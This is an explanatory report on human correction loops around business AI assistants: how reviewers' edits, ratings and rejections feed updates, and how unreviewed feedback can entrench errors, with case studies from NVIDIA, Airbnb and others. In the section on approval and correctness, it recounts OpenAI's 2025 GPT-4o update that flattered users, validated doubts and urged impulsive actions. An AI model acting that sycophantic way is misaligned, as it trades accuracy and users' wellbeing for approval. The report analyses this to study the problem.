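# Human Corrections to AI Outputs in Business Workflows, and How Unreviewed Feedback Entrenches Errors

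## How a correction loop works

In a correction loop, people's corrections to an AI system's outputs, or the lack of corrections, change how the system handles later cases. Businesses build these loops around systems that draft letters to customers, sort invoices, answer employees' questions about company policy, or decide which claims to pay. Most of the recent systems use a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece using numerical weights set during training.

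In this report, "assistant" means the deployed AI system, whatever its job. The reviewer is the person who checks the assistant's output, before or after the output takes effect. A correction is any human act that marks an output as wrong or replaces it, including an edit, a rejection, an override or a bad rating.

A correction loop is appealing because staff check the assistant's work anyway, so the business has already paid for the knowledge in each correction. However, reviewers miss some errors, and a loop has no built-in way to distinguish outputs that reviewers found correct from outputs whose errors they missed.

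### The parts of a loop

The assistant produces an output, a reviewer accepts or corrects it, and software records the result. A later update then uses the record to change the assistant.

Many assistants use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the closest matches to the text the model reads before answering. A wrong answer may therefore come from a bad search or an outdated document, even when the model is working correctly.

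*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists four actions that a policy might permit at the review step: confirm, correct, abstain or escalate. It also recommends measuring how often reviewers accept a wrong output and how often they "correct" a right one. False corrections are easy to overlook, yet they can enter the record with the same standing as good ones.

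Records vary widely in detail. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal NVIDIA assistant that stores the question, answer, retrieved documents and prompt for every reply, and keeps users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a second database. In the sparsest cases, a user gives only one verdict on one result. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of learning after deployment under that condition.

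An update is a change to the assistant's weights, instructions, knowledge base, memory or thresholds. Tan and colleagues write the step compactly. Let θ stand for the weights, M for the lasting material stored outside them (memories, say), and H for the history of tasks and feedback so far. An update procedure U then gives the state after task t:

(θₜ, Mₜ) = U(θₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

U may change θ, M or both. It may also do nothing, and then the business has review but no loop.

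Fixing an output is therefore separate from changing the system. A clerk who rewrites a bad letter has helped only one customer. In *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (2026), George Andrikopoulos, an independent researcher with a background in systems engineering, sets out three further steps: naming the class of error, drafting a rule broad enough to prevent at least two different future errors, and storing the rule where the next session will load it. One-off errors need no rule, but for recurring errors the loop closes only when the rule is stored.

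Checking also happens in two places. Output review checks a single output of the assistant, such as a decision to refund a customer. Feedback review checks a correction or a recorded outcome before it changes the system, to decide whether the assistant should treat all similar cases the same way. A reviewer may be right to refund one customer as a gesture of goodwill, but that decision may be a poor guide to general policy. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes both checks at Airbnb, where support staff judge the suggested replies, and then a human expert and a language model look for conflicts between the staff's annotations and their actions. If a loop has only output review, whatever the reviewer clicked goes into the update unchecked.

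### An example with numbers

In this invented example, a retailer receives 1,000 refund claims, of which 100 are ineligible because, say, the return period has run out. An AI assistant screens all the claims and flags those it classes as ineligible. It flags 80 of the 100 ineligible claims and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 eligible ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 80 | 20 | 100 |
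| Eligible | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Three standard measures describe this performance. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of ineligible claims that the assistant flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of eligible claims that it flags by mistake, 90 of 900, or 10%. More than half of the flags are wrong despite this low rate, because eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones nine to one.

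The retailer pays the 830 unflagged claims without a check and sends the 170 flagged ones to reviewers. The reviewers uphold the 80 correct flags and reverse half of the 90 wrong ones. That leaves 125 refusals, 45 of them wrong, and 20 payments the retailer did not owe. Unless somebody objects, the retailer's files now hold 65 wrong entries in 1,000, and a model trained on those files would be trained on 45 eligible claims labelled as ineligible.

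### Where a correction can end up

Suppose a reviewer reverses one of the wrong flags. That act can stop at the claim in hand, or it can travel much further.

| Place | How soon it acts | Later cases it touches | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single output | At once | None | Edit again, if the letter has not gone out |
| The conversation | From the next reply | The rest of that session | Start a new session |
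| A memory or knowledge base | Once stored, sometimes after a batch run | Those for which retrieval brings up the entry | Delete the entry and its copies |
| The instructions | From the next case after the edit | All cases under those instructions | Restore the earlier text |
| A confidence threshold | From the next case after the change | Those with scores between the old and new settings | Reset the number; past decisions stand |
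| The model's weights | After training and testing, often weeks | Potentially all | Return to an earlier version; removing one lesson is hard |

A correction typed into the conversation is less lasting than it feels, because the model keeps nothing between sessions. Andrikopoulos compares it to a setting changed on a running computer but never saved to disk, which takes effect immediately but is lost at the next restart. A colleague who meets the same mistake a month later has to catch it again.

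Memories and knowledge bases store corrections in a form that people can read. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) separates a memory of facts and preferences ("the user prefers simple wording") from a library of skills, which holds procedures in numbered steps. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026), by Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues at Intel, describes a fuller process. Software collects free-text comments in batches, and a language model adds the context that each comment lacks, so that "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" becomes a complete statement about who was president of the United States in 2025. It then sorts the content into factual corrections and style guidelines. When a later question resembles a stored one closely enough, the software adds the factual correction to the documents that the model reads and the style guideline to its instructions,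 without changing the model's weights. A correction may go unused if the software defines resemblance too strictly, or be applied to cases it does not fit if the definition is too loose.

Deleting an entry often undoes it, but its effects can remain if the assistant has copied it into a summary or a cache still holds an answer based on it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for removing information from AI systems, treats deleting a record, suppressing an answer and removing the record's influence on later actions as different outcomes that need different tests.

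Instructions act on every case at once, which makes them attractive in an emergency. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline for both a change to instructions and a change to weights. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT markedly more flattering. Late on a Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took around 24 hours. The weakness of instructions is that a model follows them with high probability but, Andrikopoulos notes, never with certainty. Conflicting rules also make the output less predictable without producing an error message.

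Adjusting a threshold, unlike everything else in the table, changes who looks at an output but not the output itself. Many assistants attach a confidence score to each answer. Software acts on answers above the threshold and sends the others to a reviewer, so raising the threshold generally makes automatic answers fewer but more accurate. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds. The software accepts cases beyond one, rejects cases beyond the other, and sends those in between to people.

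Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, redefine precision and recall for such a gate. Precision is the share of automatic answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct answers that go through automatically. In their experiment on a small model answering reading questions, a scorer trained to predict correctness reached 95% precision and 76% recall at a threshold of 0.5. The model's self-reported confidence took only eight distinct values over 10,705 answers, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. If a manager lowers the threshold because of a long run of acceptances, fewer outputs reach a reviewer, and the business loses checks that might have shown the change to be a mistake.

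The deepest change a correction can make is to the model's weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which shifts its weights so that it is more likely to produce similar outputs. In reinforcement learning, a related method, the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one such signal in the update it withdrew. Weight updates are slow, partly because someone has to prepare the data. Zhao and colleagues report that updating the models took three months under Airbnb's earlier process. The effects of an update are also hard to foresee. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) points out that an update that helps with one task can hurt others.

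Reverting to an older version of the model undoes every change made since then, including the good ones. Removing a single lesson is harder. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), even partial retraining is prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights or more. A business that fine-tunes a small model can more easily start again from the original model without the bad examples, provided it kept the examples and can tell which ones were bad.

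Some evidence supports trying corrections in the text a model reads before updating its weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a small model streams of related tasks, 109 in all. Adding records of past attempts to the model's text raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. The feedback came from automatic graders, so these results provide little evidence about corrections by busy staff.

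Choosing where to apply a correction requires diagnosing what went wrong. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in which the fix depends on the type of failure: a missing article goes into the knowledge base, a badly ranked one becomes training data for the ranking model, and a faulty trigger leads to an edited rule. Logs from live use go to review queues and never change the system directly, and the team replays past cases against each update before adopting it. In the refund example, suppose the assistant flags valid claims because the stored returns policy is last year's. Replacing the document would fix the cause, while retraining the model on the reversals would address only the mistaken flags.

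### What counts as an entrenched error

An entrenched error is one that the loop has made more frequent, harder to detect or harder to remove than it would be in the same assistant without updates. A mistake that an assistant has made since its first day, always at the same rate and just as visibly, is persistent, but the loop has not entrenched it. Any one of the three conditions is enough, so an error can become rarer and still count as entrenched if the remaining instances occur where nobody checks.

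When someone fixes an error without logging the correction, whether the error merely persists or can become entrenched depends on how the business treats unlogged cases. For example, a clerk notices that a drafted letter cites the wrong deadline, fixes it and logs nothing. If the loop uses only logged corrections, the assistant goes on citing the wrong deadline as before. If the loop treats an unlogged case as an acceptance, the faulty draft is recorded as a good one, and the next update may use it as an example to imitate, which can entrench the error.

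If a reviewer approves a correct draft without reading it, the record of the check is worthless, but there is no error to entrench. If the draft is wrong, the approval alone does not entrench the error, because it does not yet change how later cases are handled. Training the model on the approved draft could change that, and so could a manager who sees a high approval rate and exempts that type of letter from review. The exemption would make the error harder to detect, even with no change to the model.

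The hardest case is the customer who gives up. The retailer wrongly refuses a refund, the customer writes twice and then stops, and after two weeks the software closes the file and counts the customer as satisfied, though no one has approved anything. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this pattern an outcome feedback loop: a decision affects an outcome, which then returns as training data. Once an update counts closed files as successes, the refusal is entrenched if refusals like it become more common or harder to find. They are already hard to find, because a customer who gives up makes no further complaint that could expose the mistake.

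### The argument for entrenchment

The case for expecting such errors rests on four premises.

1. Some errors pass review.
2. The business records what passes as correct.
3. Updates learn from that record.
4. Nothing independent contradicts the record.

If all four hold, updates push the assistant toward repeating the errors that reviewers missed. This mechanism is older than language models. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) describes machine learning systems whose use alters their training data, so a model learns partly from its own predictions.

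This conclusion applies only to the errors that pass, not to the assistant's overall quality. The retailer's record also contains 45 reversals, and the assistant learns the right lesson from each, so a loop could raise average accuracy while entrenching particular errors. Finding out which effect is larger would require measurement.

Each premise can also fail. Few would dispute that some errors pass review, but their pattern matters as much as their number. Misses concentrated in one type of claim add up to a consistent wrong rule, while random misses add noise to the record. The premise about recording fails if a business records unchecked outputs separately from those a reviewer confirmed, because a lack of correction then no longer counts as approval. Updates don't use the record where each correction changes only a single output, and they use less of it where feedback review removes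 doubtful entries first.

A business can probably act most directly on the premise about independent evidence. According to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), there is no model feedback loop when cases and their labels join the training data regardless of the decision taken. An audit sample, meaning cases drawn at random and judged independently of the assistant, comes close to that condition. If the retailer gave 50 random claims to staff who could not see the assistant's flags, they might find some of the wrong refusals and wrong payments. Appeals also provide evidence against the record, but only in the cases of customers who persist.

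## What ratings, edits and rejections tell a business

Appeals are one of several signals people leave about an assistant's work. Most of the others come from customers trying to solve a problem or staff trying to clear a queue, and few of these people are trying to judge whether an output was correct. A business that uses these signals to update the assistant has to work out what each one measures.

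| Signal | Who gives it | What it measures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The customer or employee who asked | Satisfaction with one answer | Few people rate, and they can like a wrong answer |
| Edit | The reviewer | The gap between the draft and what the reviewer would send | Mixes factual fixes with changes of tone |
| Acceptance or rejection | The reviewer | Whether the reviewer used the output | A rejection has several possible causes |
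| Free-text reason | Either | What the person believes went wrong | The person rarely sees the assistant's inner steps |
| Flagged gap in knowledge | The reviewer or an expert | Information the assistant lacked | The information may exist where the assistant cannot reach it |
| Repeat contact | The customer | A problem that may be unsolved | The customer may have a new question |
| Silence | Anyone who does nothing | Nothing directly | Satisfied people and people who gave up look the same |

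### Who leaves a rating

Rating an answer takes one click, but most users don't do it, and those who do are not a random sample. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), people leave feedback because an answer delighted them or, far more often, because something went wrong. The paper cites a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from a plain count of the feedback and at 83% after correcting for who responds.

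A short calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that a share q of answers is good, that users rate a good answer with probability a and a bad one with probability b, and that every rating is accurate. The positive share of all ratings is then:

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

If 83% of answers are good, but users are about nine and a half times as likely to rate an answer when it is bad as when it is good, only 34% of ratings will be positive, even if every rating is accurate.

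The paper's remedy is based on post-stratification. Software groups similar interactions, estimates quality within each group, and averages the estimates, weighting each group by its share of all traffic. This corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but by itself it does not correct for unhappy users responding more often within a topic.

A business also can't easily fill in missing ratings by asking staff to guess what users would have given. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers an assistant that guides people through manual tasks rather than office work. Three annotators read transcripts and rated them from the user's point of view. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with one another (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking), but only 0.24 with the users' own ratings.

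### NVIDIA's internal assistant

NVIDIA's assistant, NVInfo, serves more than 30,000 employees. About 800 of them use it in a given week, sending about 2,000 queries. Shukla and colleagues collected 495 thumbs-down ratings in the first three months after release, or roughly one for every fifty queries if the weekly volume held steady.

The team reports that employees are more likely to rate bad answers than good ones, yet 729 ratings, or 60% of the total, were thumbs-up. Both can be true if most answers were good. The true share of good answers can't be calculated from the ratings alone. By the formula above, it would be 60% if employees rated good and bad answers equally often, 75% if they were twice as likely to rate a bad answer, and 88% if they were five times as likely.

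Counting complaints about NVInfo was easier than finding their causes. Its router first sends each question to one of seven specialised sources, such as the holiday calendars or the company policies. The system then rephrases the question, searches, ranks the results and writes an answer. When one employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, the assistant replied that it did not have enough information. The router had sent the question to the holiday calendars instead of the policies, but the employee could not tell this from the reply. Users who left comments sometimes blamed the wrong cause.

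Shukla and colleagues traced 26 of the 495 thumbs-down ratings, or 5.25%, to routing. They read 250 by hand and estimated that rephrasing errors caused about 3.2% of the total, though the paper also mentions ten such errors, which would be 4% of 250. In one, the software expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". They classed the remaining 91.5% as "other errors" and concluded that searching, ranking and answer writing need more work. But a complaint in that group could also come from a missing document, or from an employee who disliked a correct statement of policy.

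An automatic check for routing errors, run by a language model, flagged 140 cases, but only 32 of them (23%) were real errors. The paper gives 77% as the rate of accurate detection, but that number matches the share of false alarms.

The team addressed the two causes it could name. For routing, it fine-tuned a much smaller model that matched the old one's 96% accuracy and cut the delay from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds, so routing became faster and cheaper but not more accurate. The data combined the 32 corrections with 729 original samples. Since 729 is also the number of thumbs-up ratings, the team may have treated a liked answer as proof of correct routing. For rephrasing, the team turned four real failures into 5,000 artificial examples, and accuracy on such examples rose from 73.8% to 77.5%. Neither test measured whether employees got better answers.

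### What a rejection can mean

Staff who review drafts give a steadier signal than users, because they have to respond to each suggestion before they can move on. But a click on "reject" can mean four different things:

- The output was wrong. The assistant proposed closing a chat, say, although the customer's second question was still open.
- The output was right, but the reviewer disliked it and wanted softer or shorter wording.
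- The step was optional. The reviewer opened another tab to check something that the procedure does not require.
- The interface failed. The customer had sent a photograph that the assistant could not read, or the software had not recorded a form.

In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,370 suggestions that customer-support staff rejected over four days. Annotators read 100 cases from each of seven groups, and the team used the results to estimate the causes of all the rejections. Fewer than half were model errors, 37.2% came from preferences or optional steps, and 6.9% came from limits of the environment.

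The right update depends on which of the four meanings applies. If the output was wrong, the reviewer's replacement is a useful example. If the reviewer only disliked the wording, training on the replacement teaches the assistant one colleague's style. If the reviewer added an optional check, training on it makes every case longer. If the interface failed to show the assistant something, training on the replacement teaches it to guess at what it could not see. These cases are hard to tell apart because an apparent model error may start in the software around the model. The team estimates internally that up to about 26% of rejections may come from how the software assembled and trimmed the text the model read, for example by cutting out a crucial message.

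Acceptance rates also depend on the task. Staff accepted 91.7% of suggested chat transfers but only 50.8% of suggested messages. This does not mean that half of the messages were wrong, because free text gives a reviewer much more to disagree with. Acceptance rates can also overstate quality, because some reviewers accept drafts without reading them.

Borovkov and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no click with graded labels such as "acceptable with minor edits", "incorrect" or "missing verification". In the Airbnb system that Zhao and colleagues describe, support staff already compare pairs of replies, give reasons for adopting or ignoring a suggestion, judge whether the retrieved articles were relevant, and flag missing knowledge. Each extra question takes staff time away from customers, so a business probably gets the most from detailed labels if it asks for them on a sample of cases.

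### Edits, missing knowledge and experts' answers

An edit contains more information than a rejection because it shows what the reviewer would have sent. But a correct human answer can be a poor example for the assistant. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) examines 2,760 past replies that support staff wrote for a company's referral programme. These replies raise the same problem, although they were not edits of an assistant's drafts.

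Software broke the replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked each against the documents and customer records that the assistant could consult. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved item. The staff may still have been right in the other cases, because they could see records that the assistant could not. An assistant that learns to imitate such replies will learn to state facts it cannot check.

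A model trained on replies with the unsupported claims deleted met the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for a model trained on worked examples from a stronger AI system. The deletions may have removed the facts that answered the customer's question.

The unsupported claims did help locate missing knowledge. Editors and developers used them to revise documents and tools, and the knowledge base grew from about 34,000 to 47,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The 74.8% figure dates from after this revision. About half of the remaining unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records, which new help articles could not supply. When knowledge is flagged as missing, someone therefore has to establish whether the assistant lacks a document, access to a record, or a rule for using what it has.

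An expert's own statement may also need checking. *From High Recall to High Utility* (Viswanathan, Rossello and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Cisco that reads customer plans and sales records and writes "customer intents", which are short statements of what a customer wants to achieve, such as improving network visibility to spot performance problems earlier. When subject-matter experts wrote intents directly, their statements did not always match the source document, the product or the guidelines. In a later round, the experts' statements were rewritten to fit the guidelines and then reviewed. Agreement improved substantially, though the paper gives no figure.

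Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that experts should judge candidate statements alongside the evidence, and that nobody should assume the experts are infallible. This review depends on the experts reading the evidence, since a plausible statement is easy to approve without checking.

Their test scores show why the source of a disagreement matters. An automatic judge rated the system's intents 93.5% faithful to the text the model had received, but only 37.4% correct against manually prepared reference answers. The team points out that an earlier step may have lost information before the text reached the model. Part of the gap could instead come from the reference answers, if they had the same faults as the experts' own statements. The human evidence is thin, since the pilot in which experts' feedback put average accuracy at 78% covered only five customers.

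### Repeat contacts and silence

A business can measure repeat contact without asking customers to fill in a form. Stoianov and colleagues counted conversations closed without a human operator, but they tracked repeat contacts separately because a closed conversation may not have solved the problem. In an eight-day randomised comparison, their new assistant replaced a scripted bot for some customers. The share of repeat contacts within 48 hours was 28.9% with the assistant and 34.1% with the bot.

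The apparent gain depends on the period chosen. It was 3.7 percentage points after one day, 5.2 after two and 2.9 after five. A return visit can also be about something new.

A business can easily count a customer's silence as success. In the evaluation by Borovkov and colleagues, a session waiting for the customer counts as automated if the customer doesn't reply within a time limit, and a later message opens a new session. A customer who gives up in frustration would therefore raise the automation rate.

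Counting silence as failure is no safer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with an answer but does not copy it. Software that treats copying as approval and not copying as dislike would mislabel that answer. Such rules also transfer poorly between products. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) found that fixed assumptions about what users' behaviour implies did not transfer directly to AI-written summaries of search results. The safest label for a silent case is "unknown" unless the business has tested such a rule on its own users.

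### Whether feedback tells a model anything new

Since feedback is scarce and ambiguous, a business might prefer to have a capable model review its own work. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether feedback adds anything to such a review. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model write four faulty versions of each, 2,000 in total. One version reversed cause and effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one flipped a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts lost its condition and would have deleted every account.

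The model that planted the errors also wrote short, casual complaints like those a user might type. The same model and a smaller one then revised the faulty answers, with and without these complaints, and a stronger model judged whether each revision had removed the error. The table gives the share of errors fixed. The two vaguer kinds of feedback were tested on a smaller sample.

| Feedback given | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
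|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for the smaller model, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full feedback.)

Even a complaint without details helped, and a specific one helped much more, which supports asking reviewers for reasons. The larger model found most of the errors without help, so the word "unique" in the title applies to only part of the feedback. The larger model also gained less from feedback than the smaller one did, so a still stronger model might gain even less.

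The simulated complaints correctly described the planted errors, so the experiment shows what accurate feedback can do, but not what happens when a reviewer is mistaken. On another 1,000 samples, taken from real conversations, feedback raised the share of revisions that addressed the complaint from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. A revision could pass this test even if the complaint was wrong. The automatic judge also agreed poorly with human annotators on these cases, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

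Real feedback was often personal. A model classed only 47.9% of it as relevant to everyone asking the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan is adding a preference, not correcting an error.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest why earlier studies found such feedback too noisy to help. They took the cases where the larger model had fixed the problem only with feedback, and had a judge model compare the revisions made with and without it. The judge chose the fixed answer in 54.6% of the constructed cases and 34% of the real ones. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, and the judge often chose them. A business that lets a language model decide whether a correction improved an answer may therefore discard good corrections.

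### Approval and correctness

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when users' approval is used directly in training. It is a consumer case, but the company documented it in some detail. GPT-4o was then a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, a pattern called sycophancy, or aiming to please.

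In its post-mortem, OpenAI describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still thought this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. However, it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not blame the ratings alone.

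User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to launch the new model. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was not an independent check on the training, because both relied partly on what users liked.

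In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure, but it still measures approval. OpenAI went further in its post-mortem, saying that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committing to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

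Later research has separated approval from correctness more clearly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) reports an experiment comparing four versions of an assistant. The objective version was considerably better at resisting pressure to switch to wrong answers, but participants rated it lower than the other three on respect and satisfaction. They did not rate the two openly sycophantic versions above the ordinary one, which was already quite sycophantic. The choice of version did not significantly affect the quality of participants' finished writing.

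This may be partly because people value a definite answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how users respond to refusals, found that users' satisfaction with a response is distinct from how accurate they think it is. An assistant may get lower ratings for correctly admitting that it does not know.

Ratings can also fail to show a large improvement, as in the referral-programme trial. Experts found at least one error in 25.9% of the interactions they reviewed with the scripted bot and in 9.3% of those with the new assistant. These errors included many actions unrelated to the customer's needs, as well as false statements. Yet customers' average satisfaction score was 4.45 with the bot and 4.38 with the new assistant, a difference that was not statistically significant.

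## Whether deployed correction loops improve output

An updated assistant has improved if its error rate is lower on independently judged cases. The judges must have had no part in the corrections the assistant learned from, and ideally they do not know which version produced each output. Companies often report other measures of their loops, usually acceptance, editing or staff time.

Acceptance rates, edit rates and staff time can all change while the error rate stays the same. Reviewers who stop reading drafts accept more of them and edit less, and staff time falls whenever fewer outputs go to a reviewer.

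The measures can even move in opposite directions. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong and r the share that reviewers check. Let c be the catch rate, meaning the share of the wrong outputs they check that reviewers notice and put right. If errors are equally common in checked and unchecked outputs, the share of outputs that are still wrong when they reach customers is:

e(1 − rc)

In a hypothetical case, 10% of an assistant's outputs are wrong, and reviewers check every output and catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of the outputs customers receive are wrong. An update then cuts the assistant's error rate to 8%. Encouraged by the improvement, a manager exempts 45% of outputs from review, and reviewers still catch 60% of the errors in the rest. Customers now receive 5.4% wrong outputs, even though the assistant makes fewer errors and takes up less staff time.

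An assistant can also make fewer errors by doing less, for instance by passing every difficult chat to a human. A fair test therefore counts needless handoffs as failures.

The effect of a correction loop is the difference in output between the updated assistant and the same assistant without the update. Comparing the updated assistant with staff who have no assistant attributes the assistant's entire effect to the loop.

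### Corrections within one conversation

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of correcting a model's current answer. Usually, the user sends a message about the error, and the model rewrites the whole answer with the faulty version still in the conversation. With in-place feedback, the user edits the faulty passage in the answer itself and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues from that point.

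The team tried both on five sets of problems in mathematics, science, coding and logic. Three small open models went through ten rounds, and two larger ones went through five. Software with access to the correct solutions took the place of human users and pointed out errors. On most of the problem sets, it suggested a fix without revealing the final answer.

In-place feedback did better than messages on all five sets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a model with 7 billion parameters initially got 10.3% of its answers right. It reached 46.0% with messages and 69.1% with in-place edits. On hard mathematics problems, the same model rose from 55.0% to 86.2% with messages and to 92.8% with in-place edits.

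In logic puzzles, the team could see where the messages failed because they could check each cell of the grid separately. From one round to the next, the models kept more than 90% of the cells that were already right. But as the conversation grew, they applied fewer of the corrections they received. They also became worse at inferring what else a correction implied, and eventually fixed fewer than a tenth of the wrong cells that the feedback had not mentioned. The earlier messages were part of the cause. When the team removed them, two of the three models got better at fixing unmentioned errors, though the models also kept fewer of the correct cells.

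Most commercial providers do not let users continue from an edited answer. The nearest substitute is to paste the corrected text back as a new message, and the team tested a similar method. On the science questions, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 61.1%, which was most of the gain from editing the answer in place. On the mathematics problems, the method scored 85.8%, no better than an ordinary message.

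Fifteen people who had each written at least one research paper in English also tried the methods, correcting summaries of papers they knew. They rated editing in place above sending the model messages on all five questions, with the largest gap on fatigue. Some complained that after a message the model repeated mistakes they had already corrected or undid edits they had accepted. Participants rated combining the two methods highest, and some described restructuring the text by message first and then fixing details in place.

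The models in these experiments were small by current standards, so newer ones may handle messages better. The simulated users also knew the right answers, but real reviewers often do not. None of these gains carry over to later conversations.

### Retraining on staff judgements

To carry corrections over to later customers, Airbnb retrained the models behind its support assistant. Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot with 40 support staff, who answered US customers through a messaging channel where replies were due within hours. It covered more than 5,000 cases, and each person annotated about 11 a day. The loop had four steps:

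1. **Annotation.** Staff recorded which reply they preferred and by how much, whether they used a suggestion, which documents were relevant and what knowledge was missing.
2. **Verification.** A human expert and a language model looked for contradictions, such as a staff member who preferred one reply but sent the other, or who marked a policy as irrelevant and then quoted it to the customer.
3. **Filtering.** Rules and a language model removed doubtful annotations, 14.3% of those meant for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies.
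4. **Retraining.** The team updated all three models on a mixture of new and older data. For the reply writer, it used a method that makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely.

The median times for the four annotations add up to just under six minutes a case, or about an hour a day for each person. But Zhao and colleagues found that annotators stayed about as productive as coworkers who did not annotate.

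The pilot compared the updated assistant with its earlier version and with the same kind of assistant trained through the company's older, offline process. In that process, people labelled logged and simulated conversations in spreadsheets and a labelling tool. The live annotations were more consistent with what staff told customers. For document relevance, agreement was 92.3%, compared with 43.6% for the offline annotations.

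| Measure | Before the update | Offline annotation | Live loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Recall: share of relevant documents among the first 75 found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision: share of the top eight documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Citation accuracy: overlap with the documents staff cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Helpfulness, as scored by models | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |

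Response correctness, which support staff judged on factual accuracy and compliance with policy, is the measure closest to the error rate that matters here. The share of wrong responses fell from 14.9% to 11.8%, a drop of about a fifth. Offline annotation alone would have reduced it to 13.2%, so the live loop accounts for a little under half of the gain.

These differences may be too small to rely on. The team held back the most recent tenth of the data for testing. If that was about 500 cases, the advantage over offline annotation amounts to seven replies. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores.

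The test data also came from the pilot's own annotations. A model trained on what 40 people mark as relevant will probably score well when the same people's marks define relevance, even where they share a mistaken view. This matters most for recall and citation accuracy, and it puts the offline version at a disadvantage.

When Zhao and colleagues ran the loop without the language-model filter, recall fell from 0.708 to 0.670 and citation accuracy from 0.131 to 0.112, while response correctness stayed at 0.880. The unfiltered scores for recall, precision and citation accuracy are identical to those for offline annotation. Taken at face value, these results mean that live annotation improved those three scores only when it was filtered.

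In another test, the team trained the reply writer on pairs in which staff had clearly preferred one reply, whether or not they had used it. Helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only pairs in which staff had also used the reply, citation accuracy rose to 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718. The replies staff send seem to be a better guide to sourcing than the ones they prefer in a comparison, perhaps because they have to answer for what they send.

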